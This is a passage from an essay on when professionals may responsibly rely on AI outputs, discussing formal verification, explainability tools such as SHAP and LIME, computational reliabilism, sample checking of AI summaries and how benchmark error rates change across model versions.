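For some software, independent checks are now much stronger than a hand calculation. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program mathematically and proves that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because it does not matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

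Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than five years to finish them, but nobody has to because the checker verifies them. The checker does not rely on any of Claude's claims, so it meets the requirement of independence better than the manual checks on Sleipner did.

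People do have to read the statement that Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out its limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, with inputs of less than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This rules out a large class of security flaws. But a library for opening images could satisfy the whole statement and still display the wrong picture, because nobody asked for a proof that it would be right.

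Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about AI-written proofs in general. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

Mathematics often avoids this difficulty because the statement to be proved is short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm in a few minutes that the formal statement means the same thing. The goals of most professional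 work are harder to state. A client who wants a safe building cannot state everything that "safe" involves in one line, and an engineer who tried to state it formally would need to know a great deal about buildings.

### Where checking falls short

Checking an AI system's work can take as much time as the system saves. Suppose a design takes an engineer ten hours by hand. An AI system drafts it in one hour, a full check takes six, and three drafts in ten are so bad that the engineer has to redo the design by hand. On average, each design then takes 1 + 6 + (0.3 × 10) = 10 hours, so the system saves nothing. An engineer with a deadline can save time only by checking less, which may be why the plans in the NSPE case got a cursory review. The Sleipner software examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads. Nobody could repeat all of that by hand, so a checker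 would have to choose the few calculations that mattered most, and would need enough experience with concrete structures to choose them without the software.

In some fields, users may have nothing to check a result against in time, as when a doctor uses a diagnostic system that is more accurate than the doctor. Supporters of the view can fairly reply that it applies only when users can establish that the result is right, but this leaves users without a rule in such cases.

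Checks are also poor at finding omissions. An engineer could confirm that every dimension on a set of plans is correct and still not notice that a shut-off valve is missing, because the drawing has no line for it. To notice, the engineer needs a list of what should be there, drawn from the regulations or from experience rather than from the plans. The same weakness affected Sleipner, where nobody had designed the joint separately, and it affects a formal proof when nobody has stated an important property. Users who rely on checking therefore need to know more about the task, although they can know less about the tool.

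Good checks may even encourage people to sign work they do not understand. If a proof passes the checker, its author can publish a true theorem without knowing why it is true. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are already worried about this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organisers thought the 2027 conference might receive 1,200 to 1,600, and STOC's public list contains 1,665.

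Authors may still use AI, but every listed author must be human and takes responsibility for the paper. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears on screen and explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk. If the authors upload no video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

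These rules test whether authors understand their result, not whether they know how the AI system that helped to find it works. The organisers' main reason is that researchers come to a conference to learn from each other, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is of little use to them. This reason does not apply to every profession. Someone who maintains one of the 123 libraries can use a proof responsibly without following its 180 million lines, if they know what it guarantees and assumes.

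A structure may need repairs or changes decades after an engineer sealed the plans. If a crack appears, the owner needs an engineer who knows which walls carry the load, and a record that the plans once passed a check will not show which ones do. That is a good reason for North Carolina to require engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions. This is also a harder test than STOC's, because an engineer facing a licensing board does not know what the next question will be. STOC authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organise the talk, and they can record it as many times as they like.

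## The view that users must follow a system's reasons

Some philosophers think that anyone who acts on an AI system's recommendation must follow the system's reasons, which means knowing why it gave that particular output. On this view, users owe an explanation to the people they affect, much as engineers in North Carolina must be able to answer questions about the designs they seal. A bank employee who refuses a loan should be able to tell the applicant why, and saying that the system recommended it doesn't explain the refusal. The employee needs to know the system's reasons even if the system is reliable and the decision is correct.

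### Owing people an answer

Most discussions of responsibility ask what the responsible person controlled and knew. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also considers the person affected by a decision, who can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it. Suppose a judge lengthens a prison term because of a risk score that she cannot explain. In one sense she doesn't know what she is doing, because she doesn't understand her instrument well enough, and Aristotle includes the instrument among the things a person can be ignorant of. She also fails the defendant, who is entitled to an explanation even if the sentence is right.

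Coeckelbergh's demand is fairly modest. When people explain their decisions, they seldom list every cause, and usually select what the listener needs to know. He thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else. A human gives the explanation, and the software only needs to be transparent enough to make that possible. He suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they want.

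Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that users who endorse an opaque system's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it act as the system's instruments. In their example, a business owner demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits. She must accept that the bank employee could demand the same of her if they changed places. Such duties hold between people who can share reasons, and an employee who can cite only the AI's recommendation cannot give her the reasons for the decision.

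The view that users must follow a system's reasons is too strict. People can have good grounds for relying on something without knowing how it works, as doctors do with some drugs. A bank employee could say that the system has been right about 95 of the last 100 applicants with similar finances. That would be a reason to trust the recommendation, though the applicant still would not know what counted against her.

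A person affected by a system's decision has a practical interest in knowing the reasons for it. Vaassen points out that a job applicant can look for better references if he learns that his were too weak, but he cannot plan if he learns nothing. Vaassen argues that opaque decisions about jobs, college places and insurance therefore reduce people's control over their own lives, even when the system is accurate and fair. The argument is weaker for medical scans, since a patient can't change a diagnosis by learning which part of the image led to it.

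### Why a decision-maker needs the system's reasons

A different argument for explanations starts from blame. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who uses software to help fill a management post. One of the applicants is April, a Black woman. The software recommends rejecting her, and Herbert makes the final decision. Their argument can be set out like this:

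1. When a decision made with AI seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person who can fairly be blamed for it.
2. Often, the only suitable person is the user who makes the final decision.
3. Users are directly to blame for a wrong only if they are in a position to know that they are committing it.
4. Without an explanation of the system's recommendation, users are often not in that position.
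5. Therefore users often need an explanation, and the most suitable kind gives the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues want somebody to be open to blame because the prospect of blame makes people careful and because they think justice requires it. April could be angry with nobody if a storm had cost her the job, but people built, bought and used the software that harmed her, so it seems she should be able to hold one of them to account. They concede this is debatable, since April might need only an honest answer and an admission of fault.

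Baum and colleagues focus on the user because it is often difficult to blame anyone else. Many people contribute to such software, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen how it would treat April. Even the least biased hiring system its developers could build might still be biased in rare cases. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions for decisions that matter little, such as film recommendations, and for some that leave no time for a person to intervene.

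The epistemic condition requires people to know what they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if the software marked her down for her race and sex, and he had good grounds to trust its accreditation, he does not know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation of the software's output might show him that he is. Even if the software had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode instead, Herbert might recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and reconsider his decision.

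Explanations matter most when the user and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert read the ten best applications himself and put April in his top three, but the software didn't. Her grades from Yale and her experience abroad impressed him, but he isn't certain he is right. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that it would be arbitrary for him to follow either the software or his own judgment. They add that when he and the software agree, its recommendation is pointless, since he would have made the same decision without it.

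Agreement between the user and the system is more useful than Baum and colleagues allow. If Herbert and the software were each right about 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors were independent, they would be right about 94% of the decisions on which they agreed. Disagreement doesn't have to force an arbitrary choice either, because a user who knows that the system is far more accurate, as Microsoft's was on hard diagnoses, has a good reason to defer to it. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can help, but reply that the user and the system may have equally good records, or that nobody may know how good their records are. This reply works well for hiring, because a company never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, but less well wherever someone eventually learns the right answer.

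Their argument also has the awkward consequence of giving users who fear blame a motive not to ask for an explanation. If Herbert has no explanation and is not at fault for lacking one, he is not to blame for discriminating against April. Deliberately avoiding an available explanation would be culpable ignorance, but many users are never offered one. Under Coeckelbergh's argument, lacking an explanation does not excuse Herbert, because he still owes April an answer and has none.

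### What explanation tools supply

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that really do favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. If someone eats spinach because they think it is a good source of iron, that is their motivating reason, even though the belief is false. Baum and colleagues count any information that helps to determine a system's output as its motivating reason. They do not assume that the system is aware of anything, so speaking of its "reasons" need not mean treating it as a person. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explaining outputs in this way in a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, starting from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well.

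Many of the software tools that try to identify this information use feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. One popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint gain fairly among the people who produced it.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Someone with no missed payments who lives in an ordinary area scores 0.2, the baseline. A missed payment alone would raise the score to 0.5, and a postcode in a poor district alone would raise it to 0.3. An applicant with both scores 0.9. To divide the rise of 0.7 between the two features, the method adds them in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score.

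| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **0.45** | **0.25** |

The two values add up to exactly 0.7. With two features there are only two orders, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million, so tools for large models usually estimate the values.

The bank employee now knows how much each feature counted, but not whether it should have counted. If B were a large unpaid debt instead of a postcode, the arithmetic would be the same and B would still get 0.25. To object to the postcode but accept the debt, the employee has to know that a debt affects a person's ability to repay and that a postcode may stand in for race. In the philosophers' terms, the tool supplies a motivating reason, and the user has to judge whether it is a good reason.

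The values can also mislead someone who reads them too quickly. An employee might conclude that without the postcode the applicant would have scored 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. She would have scored 0.5, because that is the score for a missed payment alone. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.6, she would have got the loan without the postcode, yet the attribution suggests that she would have been refused anyway. This happens because 0.3 of the rise occurs only when the two features are combined, and the method splits that part equally between them. A model in which A always added 0.45 and B always added 0.25 would have the same Shapley values, but it would lead the bank to refuse her even without the postcode. Herbert would face the same problem if the software had marked April down for a combination of qualifications that were each good on their own.

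Explanation tools for image-recognition programs often produce a heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the output. Baum and colleagues mention a program that labels a photograph "wolf" because it contains snow. A user who sees the snow highlighted can tell that the program relied on the background. Heat maps are less helpful when the highlighted region is sensible. A bright patch over a lung shows a radiologist which area affected the output, but not whether the program responded to the shape of a shadow or to its density.

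A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different output. The loan applicant might be told "with an ordinary postcode, you would have scored 0.5", a fact that the attribution obscured. Such explanations suit Vaassen's concern because they show people what they could change, but they can leave out how a fact counted. In another version of the hiring case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert cannot tell from this whether the bribe only cancelled the credit for attending Yale or also counted against April's character. He needs to know because he might agree with only one of these.

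### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Many explanations come from a second, simpler model. LIME, another popular tool, makes slightly altered copies of an input, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula serves as the explanation, although the opaque model still makes the decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original.

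Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, say these explanations give users "ersatz understanding". Users think they understand the model better, but the stated rationale may not be what produced the output. Changing a few pixels of an image may also produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to explain why. A plausible but wrong explanation can mislead investigators looking for the cause of a mistake.

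Baum and colleagues reply that explanations of human actions also simplify and are still useful. That is a good reply if the explanation leaves out only minor factors, but it may leave out the one that made the decision wrong. Suppose that every past applicant from April's neighbourhood also went to the same university. An opaque model that penalises the neighbourhood and a simple model that explains it as penalising the university would agree about all those applicants, so testing the explanation on them would never reveal that it named the wrong factor. Herbert might then accept the decision, though he would have refused to penalise applicants for their neighbourhood.

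A more direct test is to change only April's neighbourhood and run the original model again. Babic and colleagues favour letting users try variations like this. The test needs no second model and would expose the mistake. However, Herbert would try it only if he already suspected the neighbourhood, and a model may give odd results for a combination that never occurred in its training data.

Shapley values are less open to Rudin's objection when a tool calculates them exactly, because every score in the calculation comes from the model itself. They still depend on the choice of baseline. If the bank compared the applicant with people in her own district, her postcode would contribute nothing.

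### Whether people do any better

Humans often cannot give their real reasons either. In experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice, and they sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

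Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue from evidence about human decisions that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Judges, for example, try to ignore prejudicial news coverage, but it seems to affect them about as much as it affects jurors. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a committee of Britain's House of Lords that wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". We don't expect judges to explain their decisions by describing the state of their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that if AI systems can give explanations as good as the ones we accept from people, we should accept those too.

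There is some evidence that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the demand for algorithmic explanations to this mistaken belief.

The double-standard argument is a strong objection to requiring users to understand a system's mechanism, but Coeckelbergh asks only for the kind of selective explanation that people give each other. The argument does raise another problem for him, because if we accept people's reasons even though they may be invented, it is unclear why a system's reasons must be accurate.

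Some philosophers answer that when people give a reason, they commit themselves to it. Once Herbert says that he rejected April for lack of experience, colleagues will criticise him if he hires someone with even less, so he has a motive to act consistently. Similarly, when Johansson and colleagues later showed participants the same faces again, those they had tricked tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. An explanation from a tool like LIME has no such effect on the model, which will treat the next applicant as it would have without the explanation. This difference is real, but it doesn't help April much if Herbert's reason was false and he now applies it to everyone.

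Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human and artificial opacity carry different risks. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Human prejudice takes familiar forms, Hill argues, but an AI system may develop new ones that are harder to detect. He therefore thinks a higher standard for AI is justified. His argument shows that we need some assurance about AI systems that we don't need about people, but not that it must come from explanations, because thorough testing of each new version might provide it.

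The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a more general version of this point in 2020. She argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other aims, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. It would be better to pursue those aims directly. For instance, a company can check whether hiring software disadvantages Black women by comparing the software's recommendations for many similar applicants. This would show more than an explanation of April's rejection could.

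Baum and colleagues point out that such tests are often difficult, because developers may have no data on applicants' race or sexual orientation, and overall figures can hide a bias. But these difficulties are as much a reason to collect better data as to demand explanations. Krishnan's argument is less convincing when someone needs the reasons themselves. A statistical audit could show that the software is fair to Black women in general and still leave April not knowing how to improve her next application.

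### Models that people can read

Rudin's solution is to use models that people can read from the start in high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from a Florida county, this short rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used.

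This rule is both the model and its explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. The rule may still be unjust, but a defence lawyer can see that it counts her client's age and sex against him, and can argue that a court should not. She could not be sure of finding those factors in an opaque system. The user of a readable model can therefore give the person affected a specific reason, which that person can challenge. A model with hundreds of interacting rules would lose much of this advantage, even if it were printed in full.

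Babic and colleagues, who oppose requiring explanations for opaque medical AI, accept readable models for some purposes. They imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients would be competing for a scarce treatment, so the rules should be clear in advance, even if that makes the system less accurate. They think accuracy matters more for a program that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, because those patients want the right diagnosis and are not competing for it.

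The amount of accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data. Simple models often do as well as complex ones when the inputs are few and meaningful, such as income, missed payments or earlier offences. The case for readable models is therefore strong in lending, hiring and sentencing, which are also the decisions people most want to contest. If a readable model predicts repayment as well as an opaque one, a bank has little excuse for giving its employees the opaque one and leaving them to guess why an applicant was refused.

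Images and genetic sequences are different, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and a model has to combine thousands. A lawyer who wants a brief drafted also can't replace a language model with a short list of rules. The language model can write out reasons for its answer, but these may not be what produced it. This matters less for a legal argument than for April's rejection, because the lawyer can judge whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, however the model arrived at them.

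## The view that users must know how reliable a system is

Some philosophers think a user may rely on an opaque AI system without understanding its mechanism or following its reasons, but must have good evidence of how often, where and in what way it goes wrong. Doctors have relied on drugs in the same way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise moods for about half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. Few people think these doctors acted irresponsibly, because trials and long experience had shown what the drugs do.

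### What the drug comparison supports

In medicine, persuasive explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because participants who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

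A surgeon of that period could have explained each operation clearly, and the patient could have understood the explanation, without either of them learning that a smaller operation would be enough. When nobody understands the causes well, testing the results is more useful than explaining them. Structural engineers, by contrast, understand the forces on a wall well enough to predict them with a short calculation.

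A doctor who prescribes lithium also knows more than that it usually works. She knows the normal dose, that slightly too much is poisonous, which patients should avoid it and which blood tests to order. By this comparison, users of an AI system must know more than a single accuracy figure. Other people have also tested the drug in trials on patients and approved it for particular illnesses, and next year's tablet will contain the same substance. A hospital can buy software that meets none of these conditions. The comparison therefore supports relying on an opaque system only if someone has tested it about as carefully as a drug, which excludes many systems now in use.

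Users also need to know which questions a system can reliably be used to answer. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and that gave people with asthma lower risk scores than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. But a doctor who used the score to decide whom to admit to intensive care would have turned away asthma patients, who were at high risk without it.

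Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct. A defender of the reliability view can reply that, to prevent the mistake, the doctor only needed to know that the tests had covered the risk of death under normal care. But somebody still had to notice the odd result for asthma, and reading a model is one way to notice such results.

### Computational reliabilism

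The best-developed version of the view is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, devised it for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check. They started from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and you don't need to know how it works to expect that.

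On Goldman's theory, you don't need to know that the machine is reliable either. This is too lenient for professionals. Suppose two radiologists use the same excellent program, one because she has read its trial results and the other because he liked the advertisement. The program is equally reliable for both, but only she could give a patient a good reason for trusting it. Durán and Formanek partly fix this by requiring researchers to give reasons for thinking that their methods of testing a simulation are reliable. Those reasons may need further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say when researchers can stop giving them.

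Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and four kinds of evidence count towards its reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions. Validation compares them with data from the world, such as the results of earlier patients.
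- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that put its peak at almost the same time. The less detailed one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected, so the timing was a more robust result than the size.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that have worked before count in a program's favour. Past disasters show what to look for, as with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses.
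- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the program's assumptions are sound and whether its results fall within a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek think that expert opinion is weak on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic, and that verification and validation usually count for more. In climate science, where data are scarce, they would rely more on experts.

Gathering most of this evidence doesn't require looking inside the program. Durán and Jongsma add that explanation tools don't remove the need for this evidence, since the tools are opaque too. A doctor who looks at a heat map needs some reason to think it describes the model correctly, and the map cannot supply that reason. This is a good argument, but they are not quite consistent about what it implies. They say their theory does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary for establishing reliability.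 It would be safer to treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence, useful when available.

On this view, a high accuracy score is not enough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and the network sorted about 95% correctly. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than tossing a coin. This suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs.

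Durán argues that the network still gives nobody a good reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and the courts, and no accepted body of knowledge connects these with the distance between someone's eyes. A cautious user could also reject the network because the 95% describes only how well it sorted one collection of photographs, and nobody had shown that it would do as well on pictures from elsewhere.

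### How many summaries a lawyer must check

Users can also gather evidence themselves by checking a sample, as the ABA's ethics committee allows lawyers to do. Suppose a lawyer has an AI tool summarise 2,000 contracts. She picks 30 at random, compares each summary with its contract and finds no errors.

If the tool gets a proportion *p* of summaries wrong, the chance that a random summary is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 30 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰. With an error rate of 5%, that comes to about 21%, so a clean sample would be no great surprise. Statisticians usually exclude only those rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. To find where these begin, she solves:

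(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95% confidence, she can rule out only error rates above about 9.5%, so about 190 of the 2,000 contract summaries could be wrong. Her sample is also consistent with no errors at all.

To exclude rates above 1%, she needs enough clean checks, *n*, that 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is about 298.1, she needs 299.

| Checks, all clean | Error rates she can exclude | Wrong summaries still possible among 2,000 |
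|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 59 |
| 299 | Above 1% | 20 |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a quick approximation. The formula is slightly too strict for the larger samples because it doesn't account for the part of the batch she has already checked. A single error in the first 30 would raise the 9.5% to about 15%.

Whether an error rate of 1% is acceptable depends on how much errors cost. If a wrong summary costs the client $50,000 on average and checking one costs $100, then at a rate of 1% the expected loss from each unchecked summary is $500, so she should check them all. Leaving summaries unchecked makes sense only if the error rate is below 0.2%, and she would have to check about half the batch to rule out a higher rate.

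These calculations assume that she chose her sample at random. Thirty contracts from the top of the pile might all be recent leases from the same landlord. Even a random sample can miss errors that cluster, and knowing where a tool goes wrong can then be more useful than hundreds of random checks. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 contracts are old scans, and the tool gets half of these wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 30 would include none of the 50 wrong summaries about 47% of the time. If she knew that such tools struggle with scans and checked 30 of those, she would almost certainly find the problem.

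### What an alarm is worth

A diagnostic program's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Suppose both are 90%, and two clinics each use the program on 1,000 patients. One clinic screens the general public, of whom 1% have the disease. The other sees patients whose doctors already suspect they have it, and 20% of them do.

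| | Screening clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 10 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged (90%) | 9 | 180 |
| Healthy patients | 990 | 800 |
| Healthy patients flagged (10%) | 99 | 80 |
| Total alarms | 108 | 260 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9/108 ≈ **8%** | 180/260 ≈ **69%** |

For any proportion *r* of ill patients, the share of alarms that are right is:

sensitivity × *r* / [sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)]

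The program classifies 90% of patients correctly in both clinics, so a doctor could not detect the difference from its overall accuracy. At the screening clinic, a doctor who treated every alarm as a diagnosis would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

The program's negative results, by contrast, are more reliable at the screening clinic, where one of the 892 cleared patients is ill, than at the specialist clinic, where 20 of 740 are. A doctor who moves from the screening clinic to the specialist clinic should therefore trust the program's positive results more and its negative results less, even though the program is the same. To work this out, she needs only the program's two error rates and the proportion of her patients who have the disease.

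### Why the knowledge goes stale

What a user learns about a system's reliability applies to one version of one model, used with particular settings for a particular task and group of people. It can become wrong if any of these changes.

Models can differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields that include law and health, and lets them decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it failed to answer correctly. In the autumn of 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A lawyer who had learned from using Argon that models usually decline questions they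 can't answer correctly would be badly wrong to expect the same of Astra.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12%. It gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%, yet only about 13% of its complete answers were wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test in September 2026, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model can score this low by declining nearly every hard question, so a user needs to know how much a model gets right as well as how often it guesses.

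New versions change these figures quickly. The rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Users who remembered the old figure would have been too suspicious of the new model. The best accuracy on the test was 57% in an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis and 67% by September. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, but in October the firm had measured 11% at high effort. That month the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed.

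A system may also perform differently in a new place. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as a success in the United States, though Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The American results were therefore a poor guide to what doctors in those countries would see. The program was not necessarily wrong each time it differed from the local doctors, since they may have been mistaken or had different treatments available.

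The lawyer's 299 clean checks have the same weakness. If the vendor replaces the model every month and she starts again each time, she will need 3,588 checks a year. She could save work by keeping the contracts she has already checked, along with correct summaries, and running each new version on them. That would show whether the new version does worse on those contracts, but she would still need new checks if a client sent her a different kind of contract.

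### One output and the average

A user acts on particular outputs but can't tell from an average error rate which ones are wrong. The lawyer can narrow the uncertainty by looking at error rates for smaller groups. In the example of the scanned contracts, the overall error rate was 2.5%, but it was 50% for scans and zero for the rest. Knowing this gives her good reason to distrust the summary of a scan and trust the others. She still can't tell from the error rate whether a particular scan's summary is right, because half of them are, so she has to check it.

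The reliability view also holds that other evidence can overturn a user's trust in a system's output. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 paper on computational reliabilism, describes a system's reliability as giving users "defeasible reasons" to take its outputs into account. For example, those reasons would no longer hold for a system's analysis of two blood samples if the user learned that the laboratory had mixed them up.

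The objection is weaker when the question is whether to blame the user. Surgeons sometimes recommend an operation that kills one patient in a hundred. If the risk was worth taking and the patient accepted it, we don't usually blame the surgeon for the death, even though nobody could have predicted which patient would die. Similarly, a user who knew a tool's error rate, had good reason to think it acceptable and watched for signs of trouble can defend relying on it even when the output was wrong. A user who never asked about the error rate has no such defence. Beckers's version of the epistemic condition also suggests that users should know error rates, because it requires them to compare how likely harm is under each option, and error rates let them do so.

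Knowing the error rate helps rejected applicants like April much less, because they still get no reasons. It also doesn't settle what to do, as Durán and Jongsma accept. They give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could trust the program completely and say they were putting safety first, but still disagree about which risk is worse.

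Some critics would go further. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* suggests that acting on a system's output may require stricter standards than believing it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms. A stricter standard for action is sensible when mistakes are serious or hard to reverse.

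### Figures that users cannot produce

A lawyer can test a system by checking 299 summaries, but few doctors can run a clinical trial, so most users depend on figures from somebody else, often the company selling the system. Durán warns that developers can produce a misleadingly high accuracy figure by choosing the data and adjusting the model until it scores well. A user who repeats such a figure may sound well informed but know very little about how reliable the system is.

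This kind of dependence is normal in professional work. Doctors don't test the drugs they prescribe, and engineers don't measure the strength of every batch of steel. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are also responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though they don't fully understand them. But other people calibrate the scanner, keep records of its faults and can tell the doctor what a distorted image looks like. If nobody does this for an AI program, using it is more like using an uncalibrated scanner. The AI Act requires overseers to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", which likewise depends on providers giving them honest figures.

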